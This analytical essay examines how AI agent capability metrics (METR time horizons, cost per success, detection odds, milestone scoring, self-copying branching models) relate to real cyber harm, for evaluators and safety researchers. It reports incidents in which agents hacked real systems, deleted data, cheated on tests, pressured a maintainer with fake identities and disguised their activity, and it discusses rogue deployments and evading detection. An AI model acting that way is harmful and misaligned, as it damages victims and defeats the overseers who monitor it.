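### The gap between 50% and 80%

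Kwa and colleagues found that an agent's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, although both doubled at about the same rate. A steady error rate would make the 80% horizon only about three times shorter, so METR's fitted curves are flatter than a steady error rate would produce.

The slope of the curve, β, determines how long success on a task takes to climb from 10% to 90%. For that climb, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 81^(1/β) under METR's formula, or by a factor of 22 under a steady error rate. The table converts this growth into time using METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling and a more recent estimate of 4.2 months.

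| Curve | Growth in horizon from 10% to 90% success | Doublings | Time at 7 months each | Time at 4.2 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao's estimate for a typical single task | 8-fold | 3 | 21 months | 13 months |
| Steady error rate | 22-fold | 4.5 | 31 months | 19 months |
| METR's curve, 80% horizon four times shorter | 81-fold | 6.3 | 44 months | 27 months |
| METR's curve, 80% horizon six times shorter | 290-fold | 8.2 | 57 months | 34 months |

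METR's curves are flatter mainly because they average over tasks of varying difficulty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with METR's latest estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

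We can use a forecast of the time horizon to estimate what share of four-hour tasks agents will complete, but not to predict which ones. Someone worried about one dangerous task also needs to know whether agents will be able to complete that task.

The 50% and 80% horizons can also show different amounts of progress for the same model. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 set a record with a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes. But its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

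Part of that elevenfold gap may come from the curve-fitting. In an analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry shows that a few failures on very easy tasks can distort the whole curve. The logistic formula gives such failures almost no probability for a strong model, so the fit flattens the curve to accommodate them, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

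Barry also tried other reasonable curves. For Opus 4.6, the choice of curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit was a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model. This suggests that some of the apparent differences in steepness between models are noise, and that Opus 4.5's unusually wide gap may be weak evidence about its reliability.

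### A trend that sped up

In the original 2025 study, the 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). A straight line on a logarithmic scale explained at least 96% of the variation between the leading models. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon, because unusually easy or hard tasks in the suite shift every model's estimate in the same direction.

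Progress already seemed to have sped up. The o3 model was clearly above the long-run trend line, and a fit to models from 2024 alone showed time horizons doubling every 143 days.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a second version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. On this suite, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days if the fit began in 2024. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

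Later models provide a test of the original trend. On the newer suite, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out about ten months later, when doubling every 207 days would have given a horizon of about 5.4 hours, and doubling every 143 days about 8.4 hours. METR estimated 12 hours. The 95% interval starts at 5.3 hours, so this result alone doesn't rule out the slower trend, but the other recent models also suggest faster growth.

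An error in the doubling time affects a forecast more than an error in the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculate when agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours), starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1. That date would be about seven months later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but almost five years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures of progress and found strong evidence in three, including METR's 50% horizon, that progress had sped up since 2023. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for models trained to reason at length and one for earlier kinds. The reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the earlier ones. All-or-nothing grading of a single task can't explain this jump, because the jump appears on scales that already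 spread tasks out by difficulty.

### Cyber horizons outran two estimates

AISI applied the same method to its cyber tasks, measuring horizons at 80% success with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

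These revisions change a forecast quickly. At eight months per doubling, the horizon grows eightfold in two years. At 4.7 months, it grows 34-fold.

AISI said it couldn't tell whether the two models marked an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one, and its test suite couldn't settle this. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. If an agent never fails the longest tasks, testers can't tell how long a task must be before it starts to fail, so the upper limit of its time horizon is almost unknown.

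A separate study found a broadly similar pace, again with a much faster recent trend. Lyptus Research tested ten security professionals and found that cyber horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic used an index that combines many benchmarks, instead of time horizons. METR estimated that the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

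Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further reservations from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

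If software horizons sped up by the same factor, their doubling time would fall from 4.2 months to about 2.2. With a steady error rate, success on a single task would then rise from 10% to 90% in about ten months. On Zhao's steeper curve for a typical task, the same rise would take less than seven months. With a new model every few months, agents could go from rarely to routinely succeeding at many tasks within two or three releases, even if the horizon kept doubling at a constant rate.

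The choice of which models to include in a chart also affects whether progress looks like a jump. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes the trend look like a lasting acceleration. The public would have to wait for later releases to tell the two apart.

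In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR predicted that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and that progress would then speed up. METR now attributes most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. But Mowshowitz reports that the size of the effect in 2026 still surprised METR's team, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

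### How well did forecasts do?

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made one of the few detailed forecasts of agents' scores in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). They used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between two models' answers and has no upper limit. They then converted the rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. Forecasting with time horizons works in a similar way.

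"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by the start of 2026, the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and that general-purpose agents with a simple harness would solve 54%. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81%. The same model solved about 74% on the benchmark's own leaderboard for a minimal harness. The forecast was about six points too high for the best agents and about 20 points too low for the simple ones.

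Both misses were moderate when measured by error rate. If all the problems were equally hard, going from 54% to 74% would require cutting the error rate by about half, and going from 81% to 87% would require cutting it by about a third. Because the problems vary in difficulty, the true differences are probably larger. Still, a 20-point gap in the middle of the scale can mean that a forecast was off by only several months. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they left out the gains from letting models think for longer.

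Other forecasters did worse. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd himself forecast that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September. This forecasting error is too large to explain only by the score being bounded, which can make small errors look large. Even if every problem were equally hard, going from 32% to 94% would take an 18-fold fall in the error rate, or more than four halvings.

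Superforecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which has no ceiling or pass mark. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. A smoother measure would not have helped forecasters who expected the wrong rate of growth.

### Are the human times right?

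Time horizons depend on how long tasks take people, which is least certain for the longest tasks. METR's newer suite included 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had completed only five of them under timed conditions, so the other 26 had estimated times. Barry found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length, and that 80% of times from a single human attempt are within a factor of three.

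Random errors like these tend to inflate the horizons of models that complete the longest tasks, because METR is likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times. Barry's rough correction lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7.6, but hardly affects models released before Opus 4.5. It would lengthen the doubling time between o3 and Opus 4.6 from 3.8 months to about five. Some of the apparent acceleration in METR's data could therefore be timing noise, although Barry stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

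A task's measured length also depends on who is timed doing it. On a few real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

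METR's main defence is that an error affecting all tasks equally changes every horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues argue that even if the horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, within a decade agents would still be able to do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. That defence doesn't apply to errors that grow with task length, because they distort the trend itself.

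### A scale that runs out of tasks

A time horizon has no upper limit in theory, but testers can measure it only if they have tasks that the agent sometimes fails. None of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

This makes some forecasts impossible to check. A month earlier, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used the relation between general benchmark scores and time horizons to predict a horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos. The two were very closely related across 14 earlier reasoning models, but METR's suite could barely distinguish 16 hours from a much longer horizon.

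The ceiling that time horizons were meant to remove has therefore come back. METR is working on harder tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Each human attempt at a 167-hour task would take a month of paid work. Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours, so agents would reach 167 hours after 3.8 more doublings, in mid-2027 if each doubling takes 4.2 months.

### Would other tasks give the same trend?

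Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, bigger than the choice of curve. When METR moved to its newer task suite, the horizon fell by 57% for one GPT-4 version and rose by 55% for GPT-5. Because horizons fell for the oldest models and rose for the newest, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131 without any change in the models.

A handful of tasks can change a model's measured time horizon substantially. If METR had used only the tasks it keeps private, Opus 4.6's horizon would have been about seven hours instead of 12. Nearly all of the gap came from the model's high scores on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry thinks the result mostly shows how noisy a small set of long tasks can be.

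Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often present the trend as evidence that AI will soon replace much human intellectual work. METR's tasks are tidier than most such work. They have clear goals and automatic graders, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and none involves other agents. Kwa and colleagues tested whether this matters by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as irreversible mistakes and limited resources. Each additional kind lowered success by about eight percentage points. But among tasks under an hour, success rose by about 40 points between early 2023 and mid-2025 in both the messier and the tidier half.

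That is good evidence that the trend isn't confined to the tidiest tasks. It is weaker evidence about very messy work, because no task in the suite scored above 8 out of 16 on messiness, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A software horizon can therefore be a poor guide to a specific cyberattack. Assuming a 12-hour horizon and a constant error rate, Opus 4.6 should have completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour network attack, in about 31% of attempts. It failed all ten, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. If its horizon was instead 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the predicted success rate falls to 7%, and ten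 failures in a row would be unsurprising. Even after the model had been built and tested, the estimate of its software horizon was too uncertain to distinguish a 31% chance of completing this attack from a 7% chance.

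## Which metrics bear most directly on real harm?

Even if testers knew an agent's exact success rate on a simulated attack, they couldn't work out from it how much harm to expect. That also depends on how often people launch such attacks, or agents start them unprompted, and on what each success costs the victims. A simple product combines these factors:

expected harm = opportunities × chance of a harmful attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × damage per success

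Suppose companies run an agent a million times a year on machines with internet access. In one run in 10,000 the agent tries to break into somebody else's system, 5% of those attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $20,000. That makes 100 attempts, five successes and $100,000 of expected harm a year. The harm would rise twelvefold if the success rate rose from 5% to 60%, or if attempts became 12 times as common even if no capability score changed.

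### Which factor does each metric inform?

- **Opportunities:** records of use, such as the number of runs and the systems an agent can reach. Kazdan and colleagues note that some AI systems handle billions of interactions a day, so even very rare behaviour can occur often.
- **Chance of a harmful attempt:** refusal rates, tests of how agents behave under temptation, and counts of real incidents.
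- **Chance of success:** pass@1, pass@k, pass^k, milestones and time horizons.
- **Damage:** records of what past attacks cost. Agent tests rarely measure this.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated four factors and multiplied them: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Nearly every metric discussed so far relates to the third factor, the chance of success. Nine security experts estimated how the factors would change for one kind of ransomware attack as AI solved harder benchmark tasks, and a language model playing five different experts did the same for all nine kinds of attack.

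In seven of the nine cases, the estimates implied that the AI systems of 2025 had already raised the risk. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success, so they are least sure of the factors that capability tests leave out. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

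A single score can also combine how capable a model is with how often it refuses. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, gave agents three runs at each of 39 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 9.4% of its runs, but all 106 of its failures were refusals. On defensive investigations, which it never refused, it earned 91% of the points. The 9.4% is therefore evidence of how often the model attempts such challenges under OpenAI's safeguards, but it provides almost no evidence of what the model could do for someone who got around them.

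### When failures are cheap and nobody notices them

Some attackers can try many times, or against many targets, without consequences. A low single-run score is weak evidence that they will fail, and pass@k is a better guide. But pass@k requires the tester to choose k, and the number of attempts an attacker can make depends mostly on money. If each run costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average, so the expected cost per success is c/p. Testers can estimate this by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number that succeed.

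Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting this figure alongside success rates, and gives two examples from its own cyber tests.

| Task | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Move between machines and exploit a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

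Both success rates look reassuring, but many criminals could afford both prices. Irregular argues that testers should treat such tasks as practically solved.

These costs are averages, and an unlucky attacker would pay more. An attacker would need about 175 runs, or $667, for a 95% chance of at least one success on the encryption task. Abandoning long runs might bring the cost below the average, because successful runs stop early while failed ones often continue to the test's limit. If every successful run at the network task cost about $7, an attacker who stopped each unfinished run at $7 would spend at most about $170 per success instead of $965.

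The estimates are also uncertain when successes are rare. Irregular doesn't state how many runs it made, but one success in 24 would give a rate of 4.16%. In that case, the 95% interval for the true rate would be 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be from about $190 to $38,000.

Agents with the same success rate can differ widely in cost. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, a downloadable model limited to 80 cents per run, each succeeded in 76% of runs. Dividing total cost by successful runs gives $1.06 per success for Opus and 34 cents for DeepSeek. (Kassianik and colleagues report figures three times as high because they divide the cost of three runs per challenge by the number of challenges solved.) Raising DeepSeek's limit to $2.10 increased its success rate to 86%, but each extra success cost about $1.50. An attacker with many targets may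 therefore spend the least per success by giving up early on each one.

Progress also looks different when measured by expected cost per success. Suppose each run costs $1 and an agent's success rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, then to 10%. The first step is almost invisible on an ordinary chart of success rates, but each step cuts the expected cost by a factor of ten, from $1,000 to $100 to $10. A rise from 50% to 100% looks huge on the same chart but only halves the expected cost.

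Cost can also fall while the success rate stays the same. Irregular points out that if a model became 100 times cheaper to run, an attack that used to cost $100,000 would cost $1,000. A better harness can have a similar effect. The AI Security Institute found that its best harness solved 25% of a set of cyber tasks with about 13% of the tokens an unoptimised one needed to solve the same share.

When an agent has never solved a task, the money spent trying sets a minimum on the likely cost of a success. A run of n failures rules out only success rates above roughly 3/n, and therefore only expected costs below about a third of the total spent. A tester who has spent $10,000 without a success can rule out expected costs below about $3,300, while one who stopped after $2 can rule out only those below about 67 cents.

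Irregular acknowledges several limits to its measure. An expert attacker with good tools may pay less than the tester did, while a beginner who can't reproduce the tester's harness may pay more. Prices change, so a $500 attack might cost $50 a year later. Tests also tend to leave out monitoring and active defenders, both of which would make each success more expensive. For some attackers, the price of another run matters much less than the risk of getting caught.

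An attacker might accept many failures for a few successes. In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group got into only a small number of them. That would be a poor benchmark score, but each intrusion could still be valuable to a spy.

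### When a failure can expose the attacker

Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and a chance d of exposing the attacker, which ends the campaign. Otherwise it fails unnoticed, with probability 1 − p − d, and the attacker starts again from the same position. The chance S of succeeding before detection is therefore

S = p + (1 − p − d) × S.

Solving for S gives S = p/(p + d). The table shows the result for two levels of monitoring.

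| Chance of success per attempt | Success before detection, d = 1% | Success before detection, d = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 50% |
| 50% | 98% | 83% |

An agent's chance of succeeding before defenders notice it depends only on the ratio of p, its chance of success on each attempt, to d, the chance that defenders notice each attempt. An agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts has an even chance if defenders notice one attempt in 100. If they notice one in ten, the agent must be ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt to keep the same odds.

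Weak monitoring also makes the danger arrive earlier and rise much faster as agents improve. With d = 1%, the chance of success before detection climbs from 10% to 90% as the single-attempt success rate rises from 0.11% to 9%. For an agent with a steady error rate, this means the error rate has to fall by less than a factor of three. With d = 10%, the single-attempt success rate has to rise from 1.1% to 90%, so the error rate has to fall by a factor of 43.

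The formula assumes that p and d stay constant, but defenders may tighten security after an alert, and an agent may learn from its failures. It also assumes that detection stops the attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 case in which detection didn't immediately stop an agent. During a cyber test, the agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity, but the maintainer still refused the code.

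Testers can't calculate p/(p + d) without an estimate of d, and most tests don't provide one. They could start by recording which actions in each run would have triggered an alert on a typical company network.

### One attempt, or a long stay

Some attackers get only one attempt. A state that targets a particular well-guarded system may lose its means of access or cause a diplomatic crisis if the attempt fails. For such attackers, the relevant metric is pass@1, measured on targets as similar as possible to the real one.

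Ranking agents by cost per success can reverse their ranking by success rate. For example, a cheap agent might succeed in 2% of runs at $1 per run, and an expensive one in 60% of runs at $90 per run. The cheap agent costs $50 per success and the expensive one $150, so a criminal who can attack thousands of companies should choose the cheap one. An attacker with a single opportunity would choose the expensive one, which is 30 times as likely to succeed. If retries were possible but each attempt carried a 10% risk of detection, the cheap agent would succeed before detection 17% of the time and the expensive one 86%.

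An agent may also have to stay hidden after it gets in. If defenders have a constant chance q of finding it each day, it survives t days with probability (1 − q)ᵗ. This is pass^k with days in place of runs. An agent has a 74% chance of lasting 30 days if the daily chance of discovery is 1%, but only a 4% chance if it is 10%. If some machines are well monitored and others neglected, more agents will survive for a long time than the average daily risk suggests, because the remaining agents will mostly be on the neglected machines.

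In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected the robustness they could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months. A test that ended when the first rogue agent started running would not have measured this robustness.

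For an agent that copies itself, survival also depends on whether it makes new copies faster than defenders remove old ones.

### When partial progress is itself harmful

All-or-nothing scoring suits some harms much better than others. A thief who copies half of a customer database has already done serious damage. An intruder with a foothold on one machine can sell that access to someone else, even if the intruder never takes over the rest of the network. In such cases, the last two factors of the product become a sum over milestones:

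expected damage per attempt = (chance of reaching milestone 1 × extra damage there) + (chance of reaching milestone 2 × extra damage there) + …

Suppose an agent gains a foothold in 80% of attempts, which costs the victim $10,000 to remove. In 40% of attempts it also steals data, adding $500,000 of damage, and in 5% it goes on to take over the whole network, adding another $2 million. The expected damage per attempt is $308,000. A tester who counted only full takeovers would estimate about $126,000, which is 5% of the $2.51 million in total damage from a takeover. If the next model stole data in 60% of attempts but took over the network no more often, expected damage would rise by $100,000 while the end-to-end score stayed at 5%.

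Harm can also fall outside what a test scores. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests because a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 instead attacked a real company with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. A run earned credit only for retrieving the hidden text, so it could score zero and still do this kind of damage.

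For other tasks, unfinished work is almost useless. If an agent copies a freely downloadable model to a new machine but can't start it, no new copy is running. In biology, a written plan is far from a finished product. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether people completed multi-stage work.

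When an agent can do damage by completing only part of a task, milestone scores track the harm better than end-to-end success rates, and a sudden rise in end-to-end success exaggerates how suddenly the danger grew. If the agent must finish the whole task to cause harm, a steep end-to-end curve describes the danger correctly, even if the agent's underlying skills improved gradually.

### How do test targets differ from real ones?

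Most cyber ranges are easier than a well-run company network. AISI says that when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for triggering security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The later Zero Energy range had stronger defences, so the two OpenAI models' success on it is better evidence about harder targets.

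Active defenders can greatly reduce an attacking agent's success. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran an attacking agent on the same networks with and without defending agents. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target without defenders and none against the most effective defence. The number of machines it took over fell from 16 to zero in a military intelligence scenario, and by 45% in a more complex company network. Because the defenders both fixed weaknesses and responded to intrusions, the results don't show how much of the effect came from a lower chance of success per attempt and how much from a higher chance of detection.

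On the same company network, a smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times faster than the larger one, but the attacker still took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. The smaller model failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out.

The definition of success matters for defenders too. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which defending agents patched weaknesses 54.3% of the time, while attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time. The defenders' apparent lead disappeared under stricter criteria that reflected operational needs. Few companies, for example, would count a patch as a success if it stopped an intruder by taking their website offline.

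Tests also tend to supply the goal. Mythos Preview had explicit instructions to attack a particular network, whereas a real attacker has to decide which organisation to attack and what to steal. Tests may also leave out other steps. AISI's ranges start with initial access to the network, so their results exclude the difficulty of getting in. If an agent completed a range in 30% of runs, but had only a 10% chance of gaining initial access and a 20% chance of avoiding detection afterwards, it would complete the real attack 0.6% of the time.

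But tests can also underestimate the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that an AI system may fail at something a human attacker could easily handle. An agent that gets stuck on one step every time has an end-to-end score of zero, but it could become a reliable attacker if a person completed that step for it. CSIS therefore recommends measuring how much closer a model brings a particular kind of actor to a particular harm. A model that supplies one missing skill may matter much more to an expert who lacks only that skill than to a novice who also lacks ten others.

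Skill is also an unreliable guide to which attackers do the most harm. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) mapped the activity of 832 accounts that had misused Anthropic's models, and their findings challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques indicates how much risk they pose. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly found that language models used as hacking assistants usually complied and were moderately accurate, but rated the risk as only moderate because attackers gained little practical advantage.

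### Did test scores predict real incidents?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cyber test. The attack used at least three previously unknown security flaws. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that several independent benchmarks had already shown that leading models could find such flaws in real software and combine them to take over realistic networks. It concludes that the models' ability to carry out such an attack was unsurprising, although nobody could easily have predicted the details. Epoch AI made this judgement after the incident, but the test results it cites came before the disclosure.

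Tests were much worse at predicting whether a model would attempt an attack. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as in its own incidents. It had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no permitted solution. It later built simulations based on the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

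Neither percentage can be used directly in the harm product, because the chance of an attempt varies enormously with the situation. In AISI's July tests, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Nine of those came from Mythos 5's 43 runs and one from GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found only the four known incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one in 70 million. But in most of those transcripts, the model had little reason or ability to attack anyone. Applying the 80% rate to all of a model's ordinary runs would vastly overestimate the harm, and applying the one-in-70-million rate to hacking exercises with open internet access would vastly underestimate it.

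Incident counts include only the attacks that somebody noticed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that investigators can rarely use them to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. Analysts cannot make up for these limits by combining benchmarks, because cyber benchmarks share no common scale and do not estimate the probability of real incidents, according to the review *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026).

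The table matches threats to the metrics that describe them best.

| Threat | Most relevant metric | What the metric misses |
|---|---|---|
| Many targets, with cheap and unnoticed failures | Expected cost per success, or pass@k | Detection, falling prices and the attacker's other expenses |
| Retries that each risk exposure | Chance of success before detection, p/(p + d) | Defences that tighten after an alert, and attackers who learn |
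| One attempt at one target | pass@1 on similar targets | Weaknesses particular to the real target, and help from people |
| An agent that must stay hidden | pass^k, or survival over time | The difficulty of getting in, and the rate at which it makes new copies |
| Theft or damage that builds up in stages | Chance of reaching each milestone, weighted by damage | Harm outside the listed milestones |
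| Harm that requires a finished result | End-to-end success | How close a failing agent is, and whether a person could finish the work |
| Harmful action that nobody requested | Rate of attempts in realistic situations | Situations the testers didn't think of, and whether the attempts would succeed |

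## Can gradual improvement still make danger rise suddenly?

Agents that improve gradually can suddenly become more dangerous when they cross a threshold set by their surroundings. For example, copies of a self-copying agent accumulate only if it produces them faster than defenders remove them. That threshold exists whichever metric is chosen, although a good metric can be used to see it coming.

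### When only the finished result counts

Wei responded in 2023 to the claim that strict grading creates emergent abilities, arguing that even if exact-match grading produces the jump, the jump is in the result people care about. In Wei's example, someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

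Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict when the strict score would rise, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Hu and colleagues later forecast a strict score on programming problems by measuring very small success rates in smaller models, rather than by changing the metric.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a jump can matter to users and still be foreseeable. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected to the claim that the jumps are unpredictable, not to strict metrics themselves.

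Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts parts of both arguments. It assumes that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. It notes that most reported cases of emergence involved gains of no more than 50 percentage points, and that models very rarely went from chance to above 90% in one step. But it concedes that "we ultimately care about the nonlinear metric", and that researchers may identify the smooth metric only with hindsight.

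According to the same document, a sudden gain is tolerable if it doesn't take a model from incapable to reliable in one step, because the most concerning risks require a model to carry out complex plans reliably. Self-copying may be an exception, because an agent that can retry doesn't need to be reliable. A much smaller gain can therefore be enough to make it dangerous.

### When each copy makes more than one copy

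Suppose each copy of an agent makes m attempts to copy itself before someone stops it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. On average it makes R = m × p new copies, so one agent leads to an expected Rⁿ copies in the nth generation. In this model, called a branching process, the line dies out if R is below 1 and can keep growing if R is above 1.

*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) applied this model to computer worms, programs that spread by copying themselves. A worm is certain to die out if and only if each infected machine makes no more than 1/p attempts. The Code Red worm of 2001 tried internet addresses at random, and only about one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. It could therefore spread indefinitely only if each infected machine tried more than about 12,000 addresses.

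If each copy makes five attempts, the single-run success rates of Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 (6%, 16% and 81%) give an average number of new copies per copy (R) of about 0.3, 0.8 and 4.0. If those rates held in every generation and targets never ran out, the expected number of copies in the tenth generation would be almost zero for Opus 4, about 0.1 for Opus 4.5 and over a million for Opus 4.6.

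A much smaller improvement can also cross the threshold. The next table again allows five attempts per copy.

| Success per attempt | R | Expected copies in generation 50 | Chance of endless growth from one agent | Chance of endless growth from ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.8 | 0.00001 | 0% | 0% |
| 18% | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 22% | 1.1 | 117 | 22% | 91% |
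| 24% | 1.2 | 9,100 | 38% | 99% |

Above the threshold, a single agent's line may still die out through bad luck, so the chance of endless growth climbs from zero instead of jumping to 100%. The climb is much steeper if ten agents are released. Raising the success rate from 20% to 24% then takes the chance of endless growth from zero to 99%. An agent with a steady error rate needs only 11% fewer fatal errors to raise its success rate that much. A tester would need about 1,700 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in success rate.

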